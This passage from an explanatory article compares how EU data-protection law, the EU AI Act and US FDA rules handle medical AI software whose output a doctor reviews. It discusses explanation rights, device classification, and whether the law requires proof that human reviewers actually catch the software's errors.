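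Guidance from European data protection authorities says that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a loan. If a doctor nearly always followed the software's recommendations, a patient could similarly argue that the software made the real decision. A court might not agree, because a doctor examines medical evidence, while the lender had little besides the score.

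The patient would also have trouble proving it, because a doctor who almost never changes the results may be checking software that is almost never wrong.

When Article 22 does apply, the patient can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that this means an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, which is a contrastive explanation like "the route through C would take 2 minutes longer". This works well for income or age but is harder for a mammogram, because a patient learns nothing from being told that a few thousand pixels would have had to be brighter.

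Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the paradox because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. But it excludes most medical devices, so a patient whose doctor signed the software's result may have no right under either law to an explanation of the AI's role.

### Does either system require proof that the check works?

Once the developer disclosed the missing information, the mammogram follow-up program could avoid FDA review in the United States. In Europe, a doctor would still use its information to make diagnostic decisions, so Rule 11 would put it in class IIa or higher. An outside body would assess it, and it would be classified as high-risk AI. A doctor's ability to review the advice can therefore exempt a program from regulation in the United States, but it is only one of the requirements in Europe.

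| | Severity | Probability | Can a person review the output? | Proof that people catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Only in the exception for serious harm | Only in the exception for serious harm | Yes, this is the fourth condition | Usability testing in some cases |
| EU Rule 11 | Yes, it sets the class | No | Only indirectly, through the guidance | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, oversight must suit the risk | Yes, as part of the risk | Yes, people must be able to interpret the output | No minimum catch rate |

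The American exemption can leave severe risks unexamined if a program's documentation is good enough. Europe's Rule 11 can require the same assessment for programs whose errors rarely hurt anyone as for those whose errors often do. The European approach is probably safer for patients while it remains unknown how often human reviewers catch errors, because it doesn't let an untested human check replace an outside assessment. But it costs more, and a small company may decide not to sell a useful program in Europe.

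One American regulation for software that is a device comes closest to requiring proof. It covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion may be cancer, and it requires the manufacturer to show that the software improves the doctors' performance. Doctors and software are therefore tested together, which neither the exemption nor Rule 11 requires. But as the mole experiment showed, people can become more accurate overall while catching fewer errors.

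The AI Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and the tests must show that the system complies with the Act, including Article 14. A developer could choose the catch rate as one of those measures, but it could instead test only whether users understand the screen and can find the button that rejects a result. European bodies are writing technical standards to accompany the Act, and these could include more specific tests. The standards are late, which is one reason the European Union gave for postponing the duties.
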